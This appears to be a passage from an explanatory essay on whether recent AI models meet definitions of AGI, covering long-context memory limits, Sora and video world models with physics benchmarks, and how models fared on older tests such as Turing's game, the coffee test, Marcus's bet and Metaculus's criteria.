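Longer texts also make models more likely to invent things. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on questions about documents and found that the median model lost 10.4 percentage points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Many models became more likely to answer questions about people or things that the documents never mentioned. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) concludes that length hurts performance even when a model can retrieve everything it needs, so irrelevant or missing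 facts may not be the only problem.

The leading models of early 2026 could still fail almost every time when they had to search a whole text carefully. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, gave models about 26,000 random words and asked for the only run of five words in alphabetical order. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found it 97% of the time. The researchers then scattered eight decoys through the list, each in alphabetical order except for two swapped neighbouring words. Opus 4.6's score dropped to 1%, and neither GPT-5.4 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro got above 2%. When the decoys were all close to the right answer, Opus 4.6 scored 98%.

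This is a harsh test. Most people would get bored or miss the answer, and a short computer program could find it instantly. The models also had a limit on how much they could write while working, and many reached it. With a higher limit, GPT-5.4's score rose from 62% to 92% on the version without decoys. Still, the contrast between scattered and clustered decoys shows that the models could check a candidate carefully once they had narrowed down where to look. They struggled to check the entire text as carefully, which someone who has learned the material wouldn't need to do.

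### Rereading and remembering

The strongest argument that a long context window supplies the missing learning is that the user can get the same result. A person who studied Kalamang last year and a model that reads a Kalamang grammar before every answer can both produce a translation. If the model reads fast enough and uses everything it reads, the user has little obvious reason to care where the knowledge is kept. People also rely on notes and manuals, and a lawyer who looks up a statute isn't considered less competent for it.

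This argument is most convincing for tasks that last an afternoon, and much less convincing for a job that lasts months. A million tokens is enough for a contract and all the correspondence about it, or for the code of a medium-sized program. By Google's figures, the window holds 11 hours of audio. Six months of eight-hour working days comes to about 1,000 hours, which would fill the window about 90 times. A transcript would take up less space, but the 700,000 words that fit in the window are only about 78 hours of talk at an ordinary pace of 150 words a minute. Even the 10 million tokens that Google tried in research would not hold a transcript of six months of steady conversation.

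Size is the easier problem, since windows can grow. A harder one is that experience changes how people work, as well as giving them more facts to consult. After a thousand sentences, the linguist would need the dictionary less and would no longer make some of the early mistakes. A model translates the thousandth sentence just as it did the first unless someone adds the earlier translations and corrections to the prompt. Software can save the keys and values from the grammar so that the model doesn't have to process the book again. This makes each request cheaper but doesn't improve the translations.

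Gemini 1.5 Pro's users also had to decide what went into the context window. An experienced office worker remembers a client's habits when they matter, but users had to notice that such a detail was relevant, find it and paste it in.

The critics therefore have the stronger argument if AGI means doing most mental work as well as a typical adult. Gemini 1.5 Pro could learn within a conversation far better than GPT-4, but it kept nothing afterwards. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points for long-term memory for the same reason, even though its window was larger than GPT-4's. Gemini's long window clearly strengthened its claim on the generality reading, which requires only that a system can take on unfamiliar tasks. A model that can start translating an almost unknown language after reading 250,000 tokens about it meets that requirement more convincingly than GPT-4 did.

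### Windows, notes and weights in 2026

A million-token context window is no longer unusual. Chroma, which sells search tools for AI systems, lists GPT-4.1 with a window of that size and Meta's Llama 4 with one of 10 million tokens. The best models now do too well on the original needle test for it to distinguish between them, so researchers have replaced it with harder tests. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) describes several. In MRCR v2, the same request appears many times in a long conversation, and the model must reproduce the reply to a particular one. In GraphWalks, the model gets a long list of connections between points and must trace a route outwards from one of them.

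Models have become much better at learning within a single session. GPT-6 Astra, for example, worked out the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games while playing them.

AI systems mostly rely on notes to carry information between sessions. Software around the model saves facts, summaries and instructions for recurring jobs to files, then loads the ones that seem relevant into a later prompt. The user has less to do because the model can write and select the notes itself.

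Whether this counts as continual learning was one of the main disagreements in the comments on *AGI is Here*, a February 2026 blog post arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 were a minimal form of AGI. One commenter called continual learning a major gap and said that looking things up and summarising old context "only get you so far". The commenter thought running out of context was probably one of the main reasons the best models couldn't manage tasks that would take a human more than about 12 hours. They added that bigger models would not solve the problem, because it lay in how the models were built, and that a good fix might take six months or six years. Another commenter thought that a weak but sufficient kind of continual learning had already arrived, through agents that update their notes and work in groups. The post conceded that the AGI people had expected would have solved continual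 learning completely.

Notes answer part of the objection to Gemini 1.5 Pro. A system that records a client's preferences on Monday and follows them on Friday has, for practical purposes, remembered them. But it remembers only what it wrote down, and a long file of notes brings back the difficulties of long contexts. Notes also suit facts better than skills. A chess player who lists every mistake from last season in a notebook may still need a lot of practice to stop making them.

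Researchers have started to use Kalamang to test ways of changing the model itself instead. *Cartridges* (2025) trains a compact stored version of a long text, which a model can load in place of the original. *SIEVE* (2026) tries to move what a text teaches into the model's weights. If that worked reliably, a model given the grammar once could retain some Kalamang in its next conversation.

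## Whether generating video shows an understanding of the physical world

Gemini 1.5 Pro could answer questions about a silent film, whereas Sora could generate silent video. To generate a convincing video of a busy street, a system has to get many small events right, such as how a coat swings or where a cyclist reappears after passing behind a bus. OpenAI thought Sora was starting to learn how the physical world works from its training videos. If so, it had the beginnings of the world model that Marcus and Davis thought language models lacked. Later experiments suggest that video models learn a lot about how moving things usually look but are much less reliable at predicting what will happen next.

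### How Sora made a video

A minute of full high-definition video at 30 frames a second contains nearly 4 billion pixels, far too many for a transformer to compare with one another. *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), OpenAI's technical report on Sora, describes one network that compressed each video in both space and time, and another that turned Sora's compressed output back into pixels. The compressed video was divided into patches, each covering a small area of the picture for a short time, and Sora used these as GPT-4 uses tokens. Patches also let OpenAI train the same model on clips of any length or shape, and on photographs, which it treated as videos with one frame.

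OpenAI trained the model by adding random noise to the patches and having it recover the clean ones. The company did not publish the details, but in a common version of the method the model receives

*y* = √*a* · *x* + √(1 − *a*) · *ε*

where *x* is the clean patches, *ε* is the noise, and *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the original remains. The penalty is the average squared difference between the model's guess and *x*. When *a* is close to 1, the model only has to remove a few speckles. When *a* is close to 0, almost nothing of the video is left, so the model has to rely on the caption and on what videos generally look like. When it turned pure noise into a new video, Sora worked on many frames at once, which OpenAI credited with keeping a person's appearance the same after they had gone out of view.

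The text used to train and prompt Sora makes it harder to judge what the model understood. OpenAI used another model to write detailed captions for the training videos, and used GPT to expand users' short prompts into long ones. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that when an apple falls in a generated video, the model may understand the scene, or it may only be following a prompt that describes the fall.

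### The claim that Sora was a simulator

OpenAI gave Sora no rules about solid objects or three-dimensional space, but found that when the camera moved, people and scenery usually shifted as they would in a real place. Sora also often kept track of objects that were temporarily hidden, and when it showed a painter at work, the brushstrokes stayed on the canvas. If a prompt mentioned Minecraft, Sora could generate both the game's world and a player moving around in it. OpenAI attributed these abilities to scale alone, and showed that sample videos improved markedly as it used more computation for training. It concluded that larger video models were "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world".

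Besides the cookies without bite marks, OpenAI openly reported that Sora could not shatter a glass properly. At the launch, it also showed videos in which wolf pups appeared from nowhere and a plastic chair did not behave like a rigid object as archaeologists dug it up.

These are strange mistakes for a simulator. The physics software in a video game may calculate a collision badly, but it won't create an extra wolf, because it keeps a list of the objects in the scene. Sora's design included no such list, so it had to learn from examples that wolves don't appear from nowhere, and it learned this only as something that is usually true.

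### A sign of AGI or a dead end

Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese internet security company 360, reacted to Sora by predicting that AGI would arrive "possibly within one or two years" rather than 10 or 20, Global Times reported. He reasoned that an AI that had watched every film and all of YouTube and TikTok would understand the world far better than one that learned from text. His two years ended in February 2026, the same month that four academics declared in *Nature* that AGI had arrived. Their argument, however, was about language models and did not rely on video.

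The Chinese company Zhipu AI also said it was developing similar technology as a path to AGI (Jiang, *China’s Zhipu AI says it is developing Sora-like technology*). Neither Zhou nor Zhipu said that Sora itself was AGI, and OpenAI called the ability to simulate the world only a milestone on the way. Outside the field, the main reaction was fear (Lazzaro, 2024, *OpenAI’s Sora has left AI experts either enthused or skeptical*). People could fear fake videos or losing their jobs without thinking that Sora was generally intelligent.

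Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was the most prominent critic. Futurism's *Sora Not Sorry* quotes him as saying that modelling the world for action by generating pixels was "wasteful and doomed to failure". Tech Newsday's *OpenAI Sora launch leads to industry debate* reports that he also argued that realistic videos don't show an understanding of physical reality. For example, a generator asked for a video of a glass falling off a table can choose any believable fall, including one that is easy to draw, but a person deciding whether to grab a glass has to know what that particular glass is about to do.

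LeCun's other objection is that the exact future of every pixel is too uncertain to predict. Nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move in the wind, and it is wasteful for a system to try. His alternative, V-JEPA, predicts an abstract summary of the scene instead of its pixels (The Decoder's *Meta's chief AI researcher says OpenAI's "world simulator" Sora is a dead end*). In a later study, LeCun and his colleagues found that V-JEPA had learned some basic intuitive physics from videos (The Decoder's *Well, it looks like Meta's Yann LeCun may have been right*).

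That result supports LeCun's preference for abstract prediction, but it weakens another objection to Sora, that no system can learn physics just by watching. In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) set out both this objection and the case for video models. Unlike a child, who can push over a tower of blocks and see the effect, a model that only watches has to work out from recordings which events cause others and which merely tend to occur together. Supporters reply that a model couldn't keep predicting the next frame correctly without some grasp of gravity and solid objects, just as language models had to learn grammar to predict text.

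The day after the launch, Gary Marcus found several physically impossible events in OpenAI's own sample videos. In one, a man in a tan shirt walks behind a man in a blue shirt and disappears. Marcus, in *Sora still appears to have trouble*, notes that children may be born with some sense that hidden objects continue to exist. OpenAI had claimed only that Sora kept track of hidden objects "often, though not always", so both sides accepted that it made such errors. They disagreed about whether more training would remove the errors or whether the errors showed that Sora had learned the wrong kind of thing. To settle this, researchers needed videos in which they knew exactly what should happen.

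### Balls in a simulated world

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) couldn't examine Sora's training data, so they trained their own models for *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*. These had the same general design as Sora but were much simpler to study, because they were trained only on simulated videos of coloured shapes. The researchers controlled every speed and size in the training videos, so they could test the models on values they had left out.

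In one type of video, two balls roll towards each other and collide without losing energy. If their masses are *m*₁ and *m*₂ and their velocities are *v*₁ and *v*₂, the first ball's velocity afterwards is

*v*₁′ = ((*m*₁ − *m*₂)*v*₁ + 2*m*₂*v*₂) / (*m*₁ + *m*₂)

and swapping the labels gives the second ball's. Suppose the first ball is four times as heavy as the second, and they meet at speeds of 1 and −1, the minus sign meaning that the second is moving left. The heavy ball slows to 0.2 and the light one bounces back at 2.2. All the balls had the same density, so a model could judge their masses from their sizes. It received the first three frames, which were enough to show the speeds, and generated the rest. The same formula works for any speed, so a model that had learned it should do just as well with faster balls than it had ever seen.

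The models handled combinations of speeds missing from the middle of the training range, but made large errors beyond its edges. In the simplest videos, which show one ball rolling at a constant speed, one of the larger models had an average speed error of 0.012 within the training range, barely above the 0.010 that came from the measuring method itself. Outside the range, the error was 0.427, about 35 times as high. Using larger models or a hundred times as many videos did not reliably reduce it.

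Further tests suggested that the models were copying the most similar example they had seen. When Kang and colleagues trained a model only on videos of fast balls, it made slow balls speed up. When they added mirror-image videos, so that the fast balls rolled in both directions, a slow ball sometimes turned round and rolled back. Colour evidently mattered more than shape in determining which example the models copied. A model trained only on red balls and blue squares turned blue balls into squares and red squares into balls in all 1,400 tests of this kind.

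The models were much better at combining familiar things in new ways. In another simulation, objects fell and collided, and each video used four of eight kinds of object. A model trained on six of the 70 possible combinations produced physically implausible videos for 67% of the test cases with new combinations. After training on 60 combinations, the figure was 10%.

*How Far is Video Generation from World Model?* says on its project page that video generation "fails to learn physical laws", but Motamed and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that models can learn particular laws from enough data. Either description can fit the results, depending on whether knowing a law includes applying it to unfamiliar cases. It normally does, since someone who understood that balls keep rolling would not expect a slow one to turn round.

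Still, no person's experience is as narrow as seeing only fast balls, and Sora trained on a far wider range of events than these models did, so everyday requests would less often fall outside its training data. A system that fills in the gaps between an enormous number of examples could therefore simulate ordinary life quite well without having learned any physical laws. It would be least reliable with unusual events, which are often the ones people most need a simulator for.

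### Dominoes and a rubber duck

Motamed and colleagues tested commercial and research models on real events. For their benchmark, Physics-IQ, they performed 66 small experiments twice each and filmed them from three angles, producing 396 eight-second videos. In one experiment, a rubber duck stands in the middle of a row of dominoes, so the dominoes beyond it should stay up. Each model is given the start of the video or a single frame, usually with a written description, and has to generate the next five seconds.

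A program then compares the generated video with the real one. It marks every place where something moved and calculates the overlap as

area where both videos show movement / area where either does

A score of 1 means the movement happened in exactly the same places. Two similar measures also account for when and how much things moved, and a fourth compares the pixels directly. No two real falls are identical, so Motamed and colleagues set 100 as the score that a second take of an experiment would get when compared with the first.

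They also showed Gemini 1.5 Pro pairs of real and generated videos and asked it to pick the generated one. Guessing would be right half the time, so a result close to 50% means the generated videos looked real.

| Model | Physics-IQ score | How often Gemini spotted the generated video |
|---|---|---|
| VideoPoet | 29.5 | 77.3% |
| Lumiere | 23.0 | 86.9% |
| Runway Gen 3 | 22.8 | 74.8% |
| Sora | 10.0 | 55.6% |

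Sora made by far the most realistic videos but had the lowest physics score of all the models tested. Runway's model produced a typical failure, in which each frame looked fine but the sequence was impossible. In the video, someone lowered a burning match into a glass of water, and a candle appeared and the match lit it.

Sora's score probably understates how realistic its physics was. Sora often cut to another shot or moved the camera despite instructions to keep it still, and the program counted this as movement in the wrong places. Sora was also given only one frame, which can't directly show how fast anything is moving, while the table's scores for VideoPoet and Lumiere came from tests with up to three seconds of video. When VideoPoet was given one frame, it scored 20.3.

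*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) later found unclear or wrong descriptions for 69 of the benchmark's 198 test videos. Scores for Sora 2, the 2025 successor to Sora, varied widely even with the same descriptions, from 42.8 in October 2025 to an average of 12.7 in the main tests the following year. Clearer descriptions raised the average to 25.3, largely because the camera moved less. Better wording is unlikely to have doubled the model's grasp of physics, so part of the score measures how well it follows instructions.

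Even so, no model is close to 100. Rädsch and colleagues report a top score of 62.6 on the original test. They tried six models on their corrected version, where Grok Imagine Video from Elon Musk's xAI came first with 34.8 and Sora 2 came fifth with 26.5. The method that scored 62.6 uses an abstract world model to steer a video generator towards more plausible results. So LeCun may have been right that generating pixels is not enough, but too quick to call it a dead end.

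A score of 100 means that a video matches a real event as closely as a second recording would, so the scores are not percentages of human-level understanding. No person could draw five seconds of film that accurately, but almost any adult could say that a match shouldn't light a candle that wasn't there.

### Tasks that Veo 3 was not trained for

In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) made a case for video models that depends less on accurate physics. They gave Google's Veo 3 a picture and an instruction and treated the resulting video as its answer. To have it solve a maze, for example, they asked for a video in which a red circle slides along the white path to a green one. They tried 62 varied tasks 12 times each and measured seven others more carefully. Veo 3 could outline objects, remove backgrounds, show which things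 float, and sort numbers, though its developers had not trained it for any of these tasks.

Veo 3 solved 78% of small mazes within ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2. Veo 3 failed at other tasks that adults find easy, such as showing how to fold laundry. In visual analogies, the model sees how one shape changes and has to change another in the same way. Veo 3 handled changes of colour and size but did worse than chance on rotations and reflections.

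A language model may also have produced some of the successes. Google's software rewrote each prompt before Veo 3 received it, and Wiedemer and colleagues thought that the rewriter had probably solved the sudoku puzzles. But they found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve the mazes by itself from the picture. And ten attempts help only if someone can tell which one is right. That is easy with a maze, but much harder when predicting whether a shelf will hold.

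Wiedemer and colleagues compared Veo 3 to GPT-3, which was also worse than specialised systems at many tasks but could attempt new ones from a prompt. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had made the same argument from breadth about language models. Veo 3 makes the line between narrow and general systems less clear, because it is a video generator that can do much more than its makers trained it to do.

This is little evidence that Sora understood the physical world, however. Nobody ran these tests on Sora, and the best available guide to how it would have done is Veo 2, which Google announced in December 2024, the month OpenAI released Sora to the public. Veo 2 usually failed even the small mazes, often because the circle went through a wall.

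### Sora's closure and the world models of 2026

OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora. The product used a lot of computing power, and the company wanted to focus on business customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives 24 September as the closing date for the version that other companies could build into their own software. But OpenAI told Engadget that the Sora team would continue its research on simulating the world, now to help robots with physical tasks (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026).

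LeCun is now pursuing his alternative at a new company, AMI, which aims to predict the next state of a physical system, such as a factory, rather than the next token (Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*). He avoids the term AGI because he considers human intelligence "quite specialized" (quoted in Language Log, *AMI not AGI?*).

The scientific question remains open. *World Models*, a survey published in June 2026, concludes that objects in generated videos generally fall and liquids flow as they should, but that nothing forces the videos to obey physical laws. It does not settle whether training on more video could fix this or whether a system has to act in the world and see the results.

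### What a perfect video model would lack

Suppose a future model could show exactly how the objects in any photograph would move, fall, break or burn. It would score 100 on Physics-IQ but still could not summarise a contract or explain a joke, so it would fail the generality, ordinary-person and any-task readings of AGI. It would also fail the economic reading, because someone would have to decide what to simulate and what to do with the result. A robot could use such a model to preview the effects of its actions, which might help a great deal with plumbing or nursing, but the model would be only one component of the robot.

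A video model that could also simulate people perfectly might meet all of the readings of AGI except perhaps the economic one, which requires autonomy. If someone asked it for a film of an accountant filling in a tax return correctly, it would have to do the accounts to get the figures right. But it would meet those readings because it could do the accountant's thinking, and neither Sora's realistic streets nor Veo 3's mazes show anything close to that ability.

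Physical understanding is still a fair requirement for AGI on the ordinary-person reading. A typical adult knows that a bitten cookie has a piece missing and uses such knowledge all day, even in work that is mostly mental. GPT-4 showed some of this understanding in its advice on stacking eggs, and Sora showed some in its videos. People use verbal and visual knowledge together. GPT-4 could write a prompt for Sora, but it could not use whatever Sora had learned about motion to answer a question, so Sora's videos did not make GPT-4 any more general.

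## How the models did on tests of AGI written before they existed

Each side in the argument over GPT-4 accused the other of picking a standard to suit the result. Tests written before the model existed are not open to that accusation. Several were available in March 2023, dating from 1950 to 2022. GPT-4 did respectably on those that required only a short conversation or an exam, but it failed or could not attempt most of the others.

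### Turing's game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes a game in which an interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which. The woman tries to help and the man tries to mislead. Turing asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" if a machine took the man's place. In the usual modern version, a person and a machine both try to seem human, and the machine passes if judges can't reliably pick out the person.

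Turing deliberately left the body out of his test. Players answer in typed text so that nobody can see or hear them, because he did not want to penalise a machine for losing beauty contests. He wanted the questions to cover almost anything people do, and his examples include a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum that the imagined player gets wrong after 30 seconds.

Turing never set a clear pass mark for his test, but he predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the machine from a person after five minutes of questioning. Some people have since treated fooling 30% of judges as a pass. Others require 50%, the rate expected if judges were guessing, or the rate at which judges recognise real people as human.

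Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran the best-known experiments. (Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* comment, is a different person.) *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) used a public website where each judge chatted for up to five minutes with one partner, either a person or a program. Judges took GPT-4 for a person in 6% to 49.7% of games, depending on its instructions. The most successful instructions told it to be young, sassy, careless about spelling and bad at maths. Judges recognised real people as human 66% of the time and took ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, for a person 22% of the time.

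*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports a more controlled version with 500 paid participants. Judges took GPT-4 for human 54% of the time and correctly identified real people 67% of the time. If half the partners had been people, the judges would have been right (67 + 46) / 2, or 56.5%, of the time, not much better than guessing. They took GPT-3.5 for human 50% of the time, too close to GPT-4's rate for the experiment to separate the two. Since GPT-4 was a much stronger model, the test was evidently not very sensitive to whatever made it stronger.

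Turing's three-player game is harder for a machine because the judge can compare it directly with a person. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, followed his instructions as closely as they could at the University of Canterbury. They set no time limit, and they also ran the original game, in which a man imitates a woman, to find out how often judges went wrong. Judges identified GPT-4 Turbo in 36 of 37 games, after about 14 minutes on average, but were right in only 16 of 37 games between a man and a woman, so GPT-4 Turbo failed badly by Turing's own comparison.

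The model's instructions probably contributed, since Temtsin and colleagues told it to use formal language, whereas Jones and Bergen's best instructions asked for a casual style with occasional slang. The lack of a time limit is a less likely explanation, because judges in longer games were no more accurate than those in shorter ones.

Newer models have passed the three-player game. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 students and 158 paid online workers, who each talked to a person and a machine side by side for five minutes. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, judges picked it as the human in 73% of games. When they told it only to convince the judge that it was human, the figure fell to 36%. In a 15-minute version, judges picked GPT-5 as the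 human in 59% of games.

Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, won 56% of its five-minute games with the same persona. So some models from that period could pass, and with better instructions GPT-4 would probably have come much closer to passing than its 1 in 37. These experiments did not cover Gemini 1.5 Pro, a contemporary of Llama 3.1.

One objection is that researchers who write a persona for the model do part of its work. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own instructions instead. They ran the game in Finnish, with no time limit, and expected the model to fail because Finnish is much rarer than English in training data. Of 36 judges, 17 picked the person, 16 picked the model and 3 were too unsure to count. But judges usually asked only about five questions each, so more persistent ones might have done better. Machines seem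 easier to detect by ear. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges of spoken conversations were right about 73% of the time.

### A job and a cup of coffee

In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test" as a more practical replacement for Turing's test. Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* quotes his requirement that "AI programs must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". He would measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do.

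Counting jobs is stricter than counting tasks, because a model that can handle eight of a job's ten duties still can't do the job. GPT-4 could draft a letter or explain a tax rule, so it would have earned some credit on a list of tasks. But it completed only about half of the technical tasks that take a skilled person five minutes, so it would have scored close to zero on a list of jobs. Systems of 2026 can do far more of the work in many office jobs, but no system can do the whole range of human jobs, many of which are physical.

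In July 2007, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak told the magazine PC World that no machine would ever be able to "walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee". That wording comes from *What is AGI?* (2013), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California. AI researchers later turned the prediction into the coffee test. As MIRI describes it, the robot has to identify the coffee machine, work out what the buttons do and find the coffee in the cupboard.

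GPT-4 could explain how to make coffee but could not physically make it. A fairer test of its intelligence would have a person send it photographs of the kitchen and follow its instructions exactly. GPT-4 would probably have succeeded in many kitchens this way, but it might have given up in some, since it wrongly declared more than half of the feasible website tasks impossible. It is unclear whether a robot of late 2026 could make coffee in a house picked at random.

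Ben Goertzel suggested a harder test in 2012, in which a robot enrols at a university, takes classes like everyone else and earns a degree. GPT-4 would have done well in many of the exams. But even with a body it would have struggled as a student, because it would have forgotten each week by the start of the next.

### Five tasks for Elon Musk

In May 2022, Elon Musk said on Twitter that he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus replied with an open letter and an offer to bet against him. The Next Web (2022) gives the first stake as $100,000 and reprints the terms. Marcus listed five things that he thought AI would still be unable to do in 2029, starting with the easiest for most people:

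- watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including who the characters are and what drives them;
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot and characters, including points the text leaves unstated;
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language;
- convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

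Musk would win if AI could do at least three of the tasks. He had not accepted the bet by June, when Marcus and Vivek Wadhwa, a technology entrepreneur and academic, announced the larger stake in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022).

Musk would have lost the bet if it had been judged on GPT-4. The model could not process film, and a novel would not fit in its standard context window. It could answer questions about famous novels, but that mostly tested its memory of other people's discussions of them, so a fair test would need a new book. The 10,000 lines of code would not fit either, since at roughly ten tokens a line they come to about 100,000 tokens, or twelve times the window's capacity.

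Gemini 1.5 Pro could attempt Marcus's film and novel tests less than two years after he set them. Its mixed results with films and books were progress, but they did not meet his requirement of accuracy and reliability.

The last task now looks close to done. AI systems have converted some very long published proofs into a form that computers can check, though Marcus's wording covers any proof in the literature. Nobody has agreed on how to judge the other four tasks. "Bug-free" is an especially awkward condition, because few professional programmers could promise 10,000 lines without a bug. Only one of the five tasks needs a body, so software alone could win Musk the bet.

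### Metaculus's "weakly general" AI

In 2020, the forecasting website Metaculus posted a question about when someone would announce the first "weakly general" AI system. To qualify, a single system has to meet four criteria that a typical college-educated person could easily meet. That makes the question unusually close to the ordinary-person reading of AGI.

The first is a Turing test as hard as the one for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest that ended in 2019. Temtsin and colleagues explain that winning the medal meant fooling half the judges in the three-player game, which no entrant ever did. GPT-4 Turbo fell far short of this in New Zealand. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 reached 50%, but their judges were members of the public. Metaculus's administrators said they had in mind an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges.

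Another criterion is a score of at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. In "The piano wouldn't go through the door because it was too wide", "it" is the piano, but if "wide" becomes "narrow", "it" is the door. Metaculus suggested using WinoGrande, a large collection of these sentences. According to OpenAI's technical report, GPT-4 scored 87.5% on it, just below the threshold.

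The system also has to reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, working only from images of the pages and having trained on fewer than ten SAT exams. GPT-4 scored comfortably above that, but OpenAI gave it the questions mainly as text, and outsiders can't check how many SAT exams were in its training data.

The remaining criterion is Montezuma's Revenge, a 1980s Atari game in which the player explores a maze of rooms. The system must learn it from the screen and the ordinary controls, and visit all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play. GPT-4 was badly suited to this because playing did not change its weights. Gemini 1.5 Pro could accept video, but its context window held about an hour, a hundredth of the permitted practice.

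Metaculus added a condition to rule out four specialised programs joined together, which the researcher Andy Matuschak quotes in his notes. The system must be "unified" enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress while it plays a game.

In early 2022, the median forecast date for the question was around 2040. By the time a play-money market called *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened, the median was 18 October 2025. Traders in that market were more doubtful and at one point put the chance at 29%. One trader bet against it, correctly seeing the Atari game and the "unified" condition as obstacles.

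The question stayed open after the October date passed. In February 2026, Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relayed a post in which Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four criteria as met, with only the Atari game outstanding. His count was generous because he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, while Metaculus required one system to do everything. GPT-3 also scored only about 78% on WinoGrande and just under 90% on an older, smaller set of schemas.

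People were bad at predicting which criterion models would meet last. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a post from May 2023, called the Turing test the hardest because it is the only one in which an opponent tries to make the machine fail. By Mollick's count, models passed the Turing test while the criterion based on an old video game was still unmet.

### Failures of body and failures of ability

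The table leaves out Goertzel's student robot, which no one has tried to build.

| Test | Date | GPT-4 or Gemini 1.5 Pro | What was missing | Systems since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's forecast: fool 30% of judges in five minutes | 1950 | GPT-4 met it, with one partner at a time | Nothing | Met |
| Turing's three-player game | 1950 | GPT-4 Turbo failed | Ability, or better instructions | GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and others passed |
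| Employment test | 2005 | GPT-4 failed | Ability, and a body for manual jobs | Not met |
| Coffee test | 2007 | Neither could attempt it | A body | Unclear |
| Metaculus: Loebner silver | 2020 | GPT-4 Turbo failed | Ability, or better instructions | Met only with lay judges |
| Metaculus: Winograd schemas | 2020 | GPT-4 just missed | A little accuracy | Reported as met |
| Metaculus: SAT mathematics | 2020 | GPT-4 reached the score | Proof that it met the conditions | Reported as met |
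| Metaculus: Atari game | 2020 | Neither could learn from so much play | Ability | Outstanding in February 2026 |
| Marcus: film | 2022 | Gemini made mistakes | Reliability | No agreed verdict |
| Marcus: novel | 2022 | Gemini could attempt it | Reliability | No agreed verdict |
| Marcus: cook | 2022 | Neither could attempt it | A body | Unclear |
| Marcus: code | 2022 | GPT-4 failed | Ability | No agreed verdict |
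| Marcus: proofs | 2022 | GPT-4 failed | Ability | Close to met |

The coffee and cooking tests were the only ones the models couldn't pass simply because they had no body. Someone who took AGI to mean mastery of intellectual tasks, as Wikipedia's 2022 definition did, can fairly exclude these two tests and the manual jobs in Nilsson's test. But GPT-4 or Gemini also fell short on the tests involving a film, a program, a proof and a video game, none of which required a body.

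### Why a pass convinced so few people

When GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test, hardly anyone thought this settled whether AGI had arrived. Sceptics may have changed their criteria for AGI, or they may never have accepted the test.

Many people clearly hadn't accepted the Turing test before language models existed. Philosophers were arguing by 1964 that it was too easy, and in the early 1980s John Searle and Ned Block argued that no behaviour could prove intelligence without the right kind of process behind it. *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* (Cohen, 2005) listed the complaints that the test was too behavioural, too focused on language and not grounded in the physical world. Anyone who already held these views could dismiss GPT-4.5's result without changing their mind.

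How the models won also supports this side. Turing expected judges to ask about chess, poetry and arithmetic. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, 61% included small talk and only 12% tested knowledge or reasoning. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs of a real person. GPT-4o without a persona won 21% of its games, about the same as the 23% won by ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, though GPT-4o could do vastly more. Some judges thought ELIZA was human because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude. A test that scores these two programs about the same is a poor measure of general intelligence, though it may still measure how well a program passes for human.

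Jones and Bergen partly defend the result. A model in the three-player game has to seem more human than a real person does, and they don't think slang and typing errors alone could achieve that. But they too now describe the test as a measure of humanlikeness more than of intelligence. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that seeing machines pass "forces us to rethink what it measures". They changed their minds after the result, but they had evidence for doing so. A machine's knowledge might have impressed judges in 1950, but it now gives the machine away because everyone expects a computer to know things.

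To find out how many people raised their standard, someone would have had to ask the same people before and after a machine passed the Turing test. Otherwise, it is easy to mistake a change in who is speaking for a change of opinion. Supporters of the test had little reason to attack it until a machine passed, and its old critics gained an audience when one did.

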